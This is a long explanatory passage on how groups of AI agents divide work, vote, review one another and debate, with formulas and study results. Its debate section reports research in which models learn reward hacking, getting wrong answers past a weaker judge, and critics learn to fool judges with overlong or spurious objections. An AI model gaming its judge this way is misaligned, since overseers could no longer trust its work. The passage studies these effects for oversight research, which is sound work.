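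Human groups make the same mistake. Discussion tends to settle on what everyone already knows, and a person with a decisive fact either doesn't mention it or doesn't press it. The strong result for Mythos 5 suggests that better models can overcome much of this, but even its groups did about 15 percentage points worse than a single agent.

### When each agent can search alone

Searching is easier to divide, because an agent that finds nothing doesn't spoil the work of the others. Anthropic tested this by asking 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own computer, and they all had the same instructions and access to a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new.

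The group running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 9.9 flaws per million tokens. For comparison, Anthropic assigned other agents to particular sections of the code, where they worked without communicating. They found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about 3.2 per million.

However, about half of the group's finds were outside the core directories that Anthropic had told the separate agents to search. Within those directories, the two methods found a comparable number of flaws per token. Much of the group's advantage came from being free to search anywhere, and Anthropic could have given the separate agents the same freedom. They might not have used it as well, since copies of one model could easily all pick the same promising files, while the group's members could see where others were looking. The group's members also built their own tools and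 specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic would need to let both the group and the separate agents search everywhere to find out how much the forum contributed.

Anthropic got much worse results when the agents' work had to fit together. It asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. As the groups grew, they merged a smaller share of their changes into the shared program. A group of 80 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and a group of 80 Claude Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but most were never merged, often because they conflicted with one another.

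Newer models merged most of their changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did this largely by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while working on shared files. Giving the agents set roles, or appointing one as chief executive, made little difference. None of the groups produced a good game, so merging more changes doesn't prove that the result is better.

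Some planning tasks divide into separate parts. In *Local Work, Global Progress*, a 2026 paper on collaboration between agents, a team plans routes on two floors, and each agent sees only its own floor. The single agent sees both floors in one prompt and changes one route at a time. The team met both of the test's thresholds in 19 runs and the single agent in 9. Taking the best of six attempts by a single agent raised its total to 16, so the team's advantage didn't come only from having more tries. The single agent did much better on a smaller version of the task, where the team cost $0.23 per run and the single agent $0.16.

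Dividing roles can fail to help even when a group uses more computation. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) tests a team on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks described in text. The team used two to three times as much computation as the single agent but only matched the single agent's success rate of 73.9%.

### From ten agents to ten thousand

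Kim and colleagues tested groups of up to nine agents and found that the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns, and their formula predicts about 157 for a group of ten. The agents in a group shared a fixed budget, and the researchers conclude that with more than three or four agents, each has too little of it left for its own reasoning. This limit results from sharing the budget, and companies that run large groups usually give each new agent its own.

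Even then, most of the benefit comes from the first agents added. Understanding AI reports that in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, performance improved most when the number of agents rose from one to ten. Further agents added much less, mainly speed. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

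The largest example, OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, used 10,000 agents, but it is weak evidence that groups of that size help, because Noam Brown doubts how much the group contributed. Understanding AI suggests he may have meant that one copy of the model would have solved the problem eventually. If so, using more agents mainly saved time.

### What speed costs

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, uses an idea from economics to describe this exchange of money for time. If n agents work on a task together, their speed compared with one agent is

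speed = n^λ

Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter. It is 1 if the agents never get in one another's way and 0 if extra agents add nothing. Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, a range close to economists' estimates for teams of people.

Suppose that λ is 0.6 and that one agent would need 100 hours. A hundred agents work 100^0.6, or about 16, times as fast, and finish in about 6.3 hours. Together they have then worked for about 630 hours, so the task costs about six times as much as it would with one agent. In general, the cost compared with one agent is

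cost = n / n^λ = n^(1 − λ)

The result changes a lot with λ and with the size of the group.

| Agents | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times as fast, 3.2 times the cost | 4.0 times as fast, 2.5 times the cost | 5.0 times as fast, 2.0 times the cost |
| 100 | 10 times as fast, 10 times the cost | 16 times as fast, 6.3 times the cost | 25 times as fast, 4.0 times the cost |
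| 10,000 | 100 times as fast, 100 times the cost | 251 times as fast, 40 times the cost | 631 times as fast, 16 times the cost |

A company whose website is down might pay six times as much to have it fixed in a sixteenth of the time, but it would waste money by doing the same for a report that nobody will read until next month.

The bottom row is the least trustworthy because the formula ignores the upper limit on how much a group can speed up a real task. In the earlier example, where 40 of the 100 steps must be done in sequence, no group can be more than 2.5 times as fast as one agent, but the formula with λ at 0.6 predicts that ten agents will be four times as fast. A value of λ measured on one kind of task with one range of group sizes may be wrong for others.

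Uneven division also wastes time. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) distinguishes the total work a group does from the time it takes, which depends on the slowest member when a lead agent has to wait for everyone. Suppose three agents need 10, 12 and 40 steps. The lead agent waits for 40 steps, so the group is only about one and a half times as fast as a single agent doing all 62. If the lead agent divided the work evenly, it would wait for only about 21 steps. λ may therefore rise as developers train agents to work together.

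### Whether groups gain more than speed

Some evidence suggests that a group can do more than save time, and that a single agent won't always do as well by working longer. In a paper released on 17 September 2026, researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, found that groups scored higher than single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources, according to Understanding AI. On one task, only the group reached the end. The researchers tested only a few tasks, so groups may not have this advantage in general.

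A larger comparison also found a benefit from communication, though not from making one group as large as possible. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares several ways of using 100 agents, including running them all separately and keeping the best result, and forming ten teams of ten and keeping the best team's result. The teams scored higher on 10 of 12 tasks, and 27% higher on average. On Carleson Formalization, a mathematics task, the best separate agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team 54.8.

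The same paper also tests all 100 agents as one team on four of the tasks. Ten teams of ten beat the single team on all four, by 8% to 30%. Growing the single team from 64 agents to 100 lowered its score on every task, and on two tasks the larger team scored below the best of 100 agents working separately. Communication therefore helped in small teams, but its net effect in one very large team was sometimes negative.

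These results call for caution for two reasons. First, the paper counts its budget in agents, but an agent that reads messages from nine teammates may use more tokens than one that works alone. Second, choosing the best of ten results requires a way to score them. A user without one would have to pick a team at random or ask another agent to judge, and might lose much of the benefit.

A group can be slower than a single agent and still do better work. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that teams running GPT-5.6 Sol outscored a single agent on ProgramBench, a programming test, but cost more. Teams whose lead agent waited for its workers took more than three times as long as the single agent. Teams whose lead didn't wait were faster, but with minimal guidance they scored about six points lower than the teams whose lead waited.

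These teams gained most on the easier tasks, whereas the teams of ten gained most on tasks that a single agent rarely completed. A designer therefore can't predict from a task's difficulty alone whether a group will help.

### Which tasks are worth dividing

A task's complexity is also a poor guide to whether a group will outperform a single agent. Kim and colleagues rate the complexity of their task sets from 0 to 1, giving the finance tasks 0.41 and PlanCraft 0.42. Yet groups did much better than a single agent on the finance tasks and much worse on PlanCraft. The most important factor is whether each agent can finish its part without another agent's result.

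Designers have some influence over whether dividing the work helps. *AutoSwarm* (2026) describes a system that tells each agent its responsibilities and what its work must achieve, and has agents review the shared work as it develops. Across three models, the system completed 12.5 percentage points more of a set of long command-line tasks than the baseline agents, though with only two runs per model. But instructions cannot make steps independent if each one needs the result of the last, as in most PlanCraft tasks.

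It also matters whether agents can test their work before they finish. Understanding AI reports that the Microsoft and Berkeley teams helped most on long tasks where they could check progress along the way. Such checks, like the clicks of Simon's safe, let a group discard failed attempts and build on the good ones.

A third consideration is whether one context can comfortably hold everything the task requires. If it can, dividing the task gives up the complete view a single agent would have had. The case for dividing is stronger when the material is much larger than one context, as in a search across many websites or software projects, because no single agent could have seen all of it anyway.

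The supply contract is a bad candidate for division because its clauses depend on its definitions, no automatic test can confirm that a review is right, and a current model can read all sixty pages at once. But a company with a thousand unrelated contracts could give each one to a different agent and lose almost nothing.

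## Whether several minds make different mistakes

A company can give the whole contract to each of several agents and accept the majority's answer, instead of dividing the contract among them. No agent then depends on another's summary. But a vote improves accuracy only if the agents tend to make different mistakes, and copies of one model may well make the same ones.

### The arithmetic of a vote

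The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that many mediocre judges can together be almost infallible. Suppose that n voters, an odd number, answer a yes-or-no question, that each is right with probability p, and that their errors are independent. In the form of the theorem that *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) applies to AI classifiers, the majority is right with probability

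P = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If p is above one half, P approaches 1 as n grows. In the earlier example of five attempts that are each right 80% of the time, all five are right in 32.77% of cases, exactly four in 40.96% and exactly three in 20.48%, which adds up to 94.2% for the majority.

Now suppose that on half of all questions the five voters share one draw, so that they are all right or all wrong together. Each voter is still right 80% of the time, but on those questions the vote is no better than one voter. Its overall accuracy is

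0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 94.2% = 87.1%

Extra voters help only on the other half of the questions. Even if the vote were always right on that half, it would be right only 90% of the time overall.

| Voters | Independent errors | One shared draw on half the questions | Effective number of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.2% | 87.1% | 1.7 |
| 11 | 98.8% | 89.4% | 1.8 |
| 101 | over 99.99% | just under 90% | 2.0 |

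The last column comes from comparing how much the vote fluctuates. If ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors, the share of voters who are right has variance p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. Independent voters would have the same variance if there were only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

of them. In the example ρ is 0.5, so 100 voters are worth about two. The number can never exceed 1/ρ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for panels of models that judge other models' answers.

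The effective number describes how much the vote fluctuates, not how often the majority is right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that the error rate of a very large vote depends on how often shared circumstances make each voter more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose each voter is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 65% on hard ones, with equal numbers of both. Errors then cluster on the hard questions, ρ is about 0.14, and the effective number never exceeds about seven. Yet the majority in a large enough group will be right on almost every question, because each voter is more likely to be right than wrong even on the hard ones. If the same correlation arose because all voters shared a single randomly drawn answer on 14% of the questions, no majority could be right more than about 97% of the time.

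The same reasoning applies when one model answers a question many times and the most common answer is chosen. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), as the number of answers grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. On open-ended questions, an answer can win without a majority. For example, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, the right answer will win over many attempts.

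### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Whatever counts the votes can also make mistakes. The mathematician John von Neumann included such mistakes in his calculations in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures from 1952 that he published in 1956. Computers then ran on vacuum tubes, and he wanted to know how a machine could work correctly if any of its parts might fail at any step.

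His simplest method runs three copies of a machine and passes on the majority's result. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the voting device reverses the result with probability ε. The new error rate is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

where 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two copies are wrong. If the copies are wrong 20% of the time and the device 1% of the time, the vote is wrong 11.2% of the time. Three such groups can feed a second vote, which lowers the error rate to 4.4%, and a third round of voting brings it to 1.6%. Further rounds approach about 1.03%, so the result never becomes more reliable than the voting device. If the device fails one time in six or more, repeated voting pushes the error rate towards 50%, no better than tossing a coin.

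This matters whenever another agent combines the agents' answers. A short program can count yes-or-no votes almost perfectly. But if five agents each write a page about clause 14, something has to decide which of them agree. If a language model does that, its errors limit how accurate the vote can be.

Adding a vote at every step also requires far more parts. Each extra step roughly triples the number, and von Neumann calculated that a chain of 160 steps would need about 2 × 10^76 copies of each part. He therefore proposed sending every signal along a bundle of parallel lines and accepting it only if at least 93% of the lines agreed. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions about 3% of the time, and one of 10,000 lines only a few times in ten billion. He estimated that a computer with 2,500 tubes would need about 14,000 lines per bundle to run for eight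 hours between errors, which was impractical then.

Von Neumann's bundles of lines work only if errors stay scattered among the lines. He added a stage that shuffles the lines, because those that had split from the same source would otherwise carry the same error into the next vote. He warned that without the shuffling, errors could grow instead of cancelling out. He also admitted that giving every part the same constant chance of failing was unrealistic.

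### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Running three copies of a program doesn't protect against a mistake in the program, because all three contain it. In the 1970s, engineers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own programs from the same specification and the programs vote. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. Each version had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each version had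 to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed in less than 1% of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

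Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong result in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees. A shared teacher can't explain these coincidences, because every fault that Knight and Leveson found in several programs appeared in programs from both universities. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

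Voting still helped a great deal. On average, a single version failed in about 700 of the million cases and a vote among three versions failed in about 40, which made failures about 17 times rarer. A designer who assumed that versions fail independently would have expected the vote to fail in only about one case.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and some of his former students blamed the result on casual classroom methods. They said a more disciplined UCLA study had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered about five years after the experiment, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that nobody at UCLA had tested whether failures coincided. Counting identical faults isn't enough, because programs with different faults can fail on the same input. They added that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and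 prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ.

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports a NASA-led repeat of the experiment with 20 versions. It supported Knight and Leveson's finding that the versions did not fail independently, though a vote among three versions reduced the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. Knight and John Kelly, one of the former students who had criticised him, both co-wrote the paper.

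Knight and Leveson argued that engineers shouldn't calculate the benefits of voting as if failures were independent, but they never claimed that voting was useless. The error matters most where failures must be extremely rare, as in aircraft, where a common standard is one critical failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level.

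N-version programming stayed rare partly because each extra version cost about as much as the original. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again. But if one model writes every version, they may share even more mistakes than the students' programs did.

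### How alike the mistakes of language models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% for random picks.

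Random picks are a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. Comparing pairs of models is more informative. On the Hugging Face questions, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than two from different companies, and two with the same architecture agreed 7.6 points more often than two with different ones. Choosing models that differ in both respects would therefore reduce agreement from about 54% to about 40%, which is still far above chance.

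Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

More accurate models also made more similar errors. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 74% of the time when both were wrong. Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since two good models could both choose the right answer and be marked wrong.

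Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that also takes into account how often two models fail on the same question. It builds on a simpler formula,

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where two models "agree" on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions: both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version, called CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

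One study sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Early results from Mamba models, which have an unusual architecture, suggested that changing the architecture may not be enough to make mistakes more varied.

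These models are old by current standards, but similar errors still make votes among newer ones less accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. If errors were independent, a majority vote among 15 models that were each right only 75% of the time would be right about 98% of the time.

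At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the paper concludes that the group "knows" the answers. This is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Shared errors can limit a vote even when the models never copy one another outright. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses models that err whenever a hidden score crosses a threshold, where a fraction ρ of the score's variance is common to all of them. If each model is right 80% of the time, a vote among an unlimited number of them is wrong with probability

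Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.2) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. This is 0.4% when ρ is 0.1, 11.7% when it is 0.5, and 18.8% when it is 0.9, so in the last case the vote is hardly better than a single model.

### Thirty agents, one name

Copies of a model also make similar choices when there is no right answer. In an early version of Anthropic's experiment with building a fantasy game, 30 agents running on one model started at the same moment. Eighteen of them each created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

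Two stories with the same title do little harm, but similar choices did more harm in other cases. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another. In a repeated game structured like the earlier example of two companies checking a supplier's website, the agents could talk, but they all adopted the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same time, which reduced everyone's reward.

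The agents in these experiments began with nearly identical contexts, so the results are close to a worst case. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on its models. The results are still a good guide to what happens when a company starts a hundred copies with one prompt.

### Ways to get different mistakes

The baseline is again repeated sampling of one model, which removes errors the model makes only occasionally, but not those it usually makes. More random sampling doesn't seem to solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Wu and colleagues that changing the randomness or the prompt didn't eliminate the similarity among one model's outputs.

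Giving copies of a model different roles only changes their prompts, so there is little reason to expect their mistakes to differ much as a result. Assigning roles made little difference to Anthropic's game-building groups, but that experiment measured how well the agents worked together, not whether they made the same mistakes.

Giving copies different information looks more promising. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* describes three classifiers that identify which speakers at city council meetings are members of the public. All three use the same model, but because they receive different inputs, they make partly different errors. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any classifier alone.

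Anthropic's search for security flaws is harder to interpret. The group with a shared forum and the agents that worked separately found only 12 flaws in common, and Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary. But those 12 are more than half of the 21 that the separate agents found, and the group also searched places where the separate agents weren't supposed to look. The small overlap shows that agents find different things when they search different places, but it is much weaker evidence that they would notice different things in the same code.

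Combining models from different developers could get past the limit on sampling one model. Suppose three models each favour the right answer on 80% of questions. Sampling any one of them repeatedly can never do better than 80%. If their mistakes are independent, a vote among the three favourite answers is right 89.6% of the time, but if they are all wrong on the same questions, it stays at 80%. Measurements by Kim, Garg and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues suggest that real models' mistakes partly overlap, and that the overlap is greater among better models. Neither group tested whether a vote among different models beats repeated samples from the best model on the same budget.

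The models also need to be about equally good. If the best model is right 90% of the time and the other two 70%, a majority of the three is right only 86.8% of the time, even if their errors are fully independent. A designer would do better to use the best model alone, or to give its vote more weight.

Several models from one developer can also dominate a group's vote. If five of seven voters come from one such family, they decide every question on which they agree. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which studies models that read images as well as text, proposes that each family first settle on one answer and that the families then vote. This gives no advantage when all the families are the same size.

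A simple majority may be the wrong rule if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose three agents must all approve a contract before the buyer signs it, and each wrongly approves a dangerous contract 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, one dangerous contract in 1,000 gets through. If all three always give the same verdict on half of the dangerous contracts and err independently on the rest, about 50 in 1,000 do. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses the votes of 28 language models on four tasks to choose how many approvals to require, and allows for errors that coincide more often on bad cases than on good ones. To use such a method, the buyer has to record which contracts the agents get wrong together, because each agent's error rate is 10% whether or not the errors coincide.

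## Whether minds in a group check one another

Checking, unlike voting, requires agents to look at one another's work. It can be very valuable on long tasks, where small errors add up.

### What a reviewer is worth

Suppose a task has ten steps, an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result. The agent succeeds with probability 0.98^10, or 81.7% of the time. If a reviewer catches 90% of the errors and the agent fixes every error caught, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the success rate rises to 98.0%. If the reviewer catches only 45% of the errors, the error rate per step is 1.1% and the success rate is 89.5%.

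Shared mistakes alone could explain the difference between these two reviewers. If the second reviewer runs on the same model as the agent and can't detect half of the agent's errors, it will catch 45% of them overall even if it catches 90% of the other half.

A reviewer can also do harm by objecting to correct work. Let e be the agent's error rate per step, c the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and f the chance that it persuades the agent to spoil a correct step. The new error rate per step is

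e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

This is lower than e only if f is below ec/(1 − e), which is about 1.8% for the agent above and the better reviewer. If that reviewer spoils one correct step in fifty, the success rate is 80.4%, slightly lower than with no reviewer. Better agents need reviewers that raise fewer false alarms. For an agent that errs on only 0.5% of steps, f must be below about 0.45%.

Models may also rate one another's work too leniently. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of the mistakes made by the three best small judges were wrong answers they accepted.

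### An argument in front of a judge

Work is harder to review when it is beyond the abilities of the person who has to approve it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two equally capable agents debate a question before a human judge. Each agent states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. The judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both agents to win this zero-sum game.

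Suppose the buyer's lawyer has no time to read the sixty-page supply contract. One agent argues that the cap on liability covers data breaches and quotes clause 14. The other argues that it doesn't and quotes the exception on page 3. The first agent now loses unless it can find a passage that overrides the exception. The lawyer has read two short passages instead of the whole contract. This works only if the lawyer can confirm that the quotations are real.

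Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while an opponent only has to show that one part is false. Both agents can give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

They support the idea with complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge with a practical amount of time (time that grows only as a fixed power of the question's length) can answer the questions in a class called P without help. If one agent can propose a solution for the judge to check, the judge can also settle questions in NP, such as whether a huge sudoku has a solution. In a debate about a question q, Alice makes a statement x₀, Bob replies with x₁, and so on. If H is the judge's verdict, Alice can be sure of winning when

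there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

If the debaters play perfectly and longer questions can have longer debates, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a practical amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to state how many are in the lower half and how many are in the upper half. If the two counts add up to 26, at least one is wrong. Bob points to that half, and Alice has to divide it in the same way. After at most seven divisions, Alice is making a false claim about a single number, which the judge can check. A range of a billion numbers takes only 30 divisions.

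Bob can do this only if he knows the right counts, and the theorem assumes that both agents have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues therefore call it an analogy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes the assumption with debates in which the honest agent can expect to do better even with limited computing power. The hardest remaining cases are arguments that sound convincing but have a flaw that is difficult to find.

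Irving and colleagues also tried a simple debate about handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of each digit. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Then two players who could see the whole image argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could choose the most convincing of nine false digits. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the honest player won on only 74.4%. Because the players couldn't fake pixels, the experiment tests debate with a judge that lacks information, not one that reasons badly.

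### What happens with real judges

Later experiments suggest that this difference matters. Debate helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, and often helped little or not at all when the judge could read it too.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this harder case with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, gave an answer and defended it. Another copy, the critic, decided whether it agreed and argued for its view. A weaker model saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and judged whether the answer was right. For comparison, the proposer also defended its answer without a critic.

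Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. In three of them, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones. In the other two, it made no measurable difference. The gains came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, which matters because training a model on a lenient judge's verdicts rewards faulty work.

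The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairings without a gain, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. These conditions plausibly explain the results, but five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

Letting the proposer and critic reply to each other made no measurable difference, and most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. The theory of debate depends on a long exchange that gradually exposes a liar, so this experiment supports the value of a second opinion more than the theory. Adding a critic also used more computation, and the main comparison didn't control for this.

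Further rounds may help more when developers use debate for training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini family on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. In such training, a model tends to learn to get wrong answers past the judge, which researchers call reward hacking. In the debate version, a critic argued against each solution and received a reward of 1 − r when the solver received r.

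| What the judge saw or used | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The solution alone | 72.6% |
| The solution and a criticism | 74.7% |
| The correct answer | 77.3% |

The two-point gain is small, but debate also kept accuracy near its peak as training continued, whereas accuracy fell when the judge saw only the solution. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, so they can't choose to stop training at that point. When Kenton and colleagues made the judge even weaker, reward hacking began sooner, but another round of debate offset this.

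A single network played both the solver and the critic in this experiment. The two roles had different contexts and opposite rewards, which was enough for one to check the other. A group can therefore check its work without a second model, although it may still miss errors that both roles share.

But the critic could mislead the judge. In early runs without a length limit, its criticisms grew much longer and it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words, which restored the balance but sometimes left too little room for a clear argument. They think fooling the judge is probably the normal result of debate training unless designers add such restrictions. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, critics learned to win with spurious objections.

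People are imperfect judges too, and Irving and colleagues worried that they might believe whatever fits their existing opinions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people on ten topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

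After the debate, the share of participants choosing the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single agent argued for one statement, which was false in half of the cases, the share didn't change significantly. Debate moved people towards the truth, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a related statement that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy on that statement rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the researchers count as a benefit, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

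Models judging the same debates gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall might be due to chance. The models started with much more knowledge than the human judges, so there was less for debate to correct.

Irving and colleagues had suggested using several judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments with human judges, the best result came from a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No method of combining model judges helped significantly, even with more judges. Model judges share many mistakes, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families doesn't make their errors independent.

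Discussion among the model judges could even favour the wrong answer. In panels of similar judges, outnumbered judges switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong, even when the correct judge had been more confident. In diverse panels, outnumbered judges switched more often when they were wrong.

The kind of evidence debaters offer may also matter. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges seemed to do better when they relied on physical evidence, though there were few judges in each category. This fits the contract example, where the lawyer can look at page 3.

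### Two witnesses in separate rooms

Each agent in a debate sees what the other has argued, but police officers often question two suspects separately, so that neither can adapt a story to fit the other's answers. In 1988, Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson turned this idea into a kind of mathematical proof. Two provers, which have unlimited computing power but may lie, try to convince an honest verifier with much less. The provers can plan together beforehand but can't communicate once the questions begin.

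Four points are each connected to the other three by a line. The provers claim that they can colour every point red, green or blue so that no line connects two points of the same colour. This is impossible because each point needs its own colour. Half of the time, the verifier picks one point at random and asks both provers for its colour, and their answers must match. The other half of the time, the verifier picks one of the six lines and asks each prover for the colour of a different end, and their answers must differ.

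The best the provers can do is to decide beforehand what colour each will give for each point. If they plan different colours for some point, the verifier picks that point and catches them with a probability of at least

1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8

If they plan the same colours throughout, at least one line has two ends of the same colour. The verifier picks that line with a probability of at least

1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12

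Choosing among several plans at random doesn't help, because every plan has at least a 1 in 12 chance of getting caught. The provers' chance of surviving 50 rounds is therefore at most (11/12)^50, or about 1.3%.

If the provers can confer after hearing the questions, they will always pass, because they can agree to give the same colour when the verifier asks about one point and two different colours when it asks about a line. A single prover that hears both questions can do the same. The test works only because neither prover knows what the verifier has asked the other.

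Questioning two provers works even when the claimed solution, unlike a colouring of four points, is far too large for the verifier to read. Adi Shamir showed in 1992 that a verifier who asks a single prover randomised questions can settle every problem in PSPACE, the same class that debate reaches. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund had shown that a verifier with two isolated provers can settle every problem in NEXP, where solutions can take exponentially long to write out and check. NEXP contains PSPACE, and most researchers believe it is larger.

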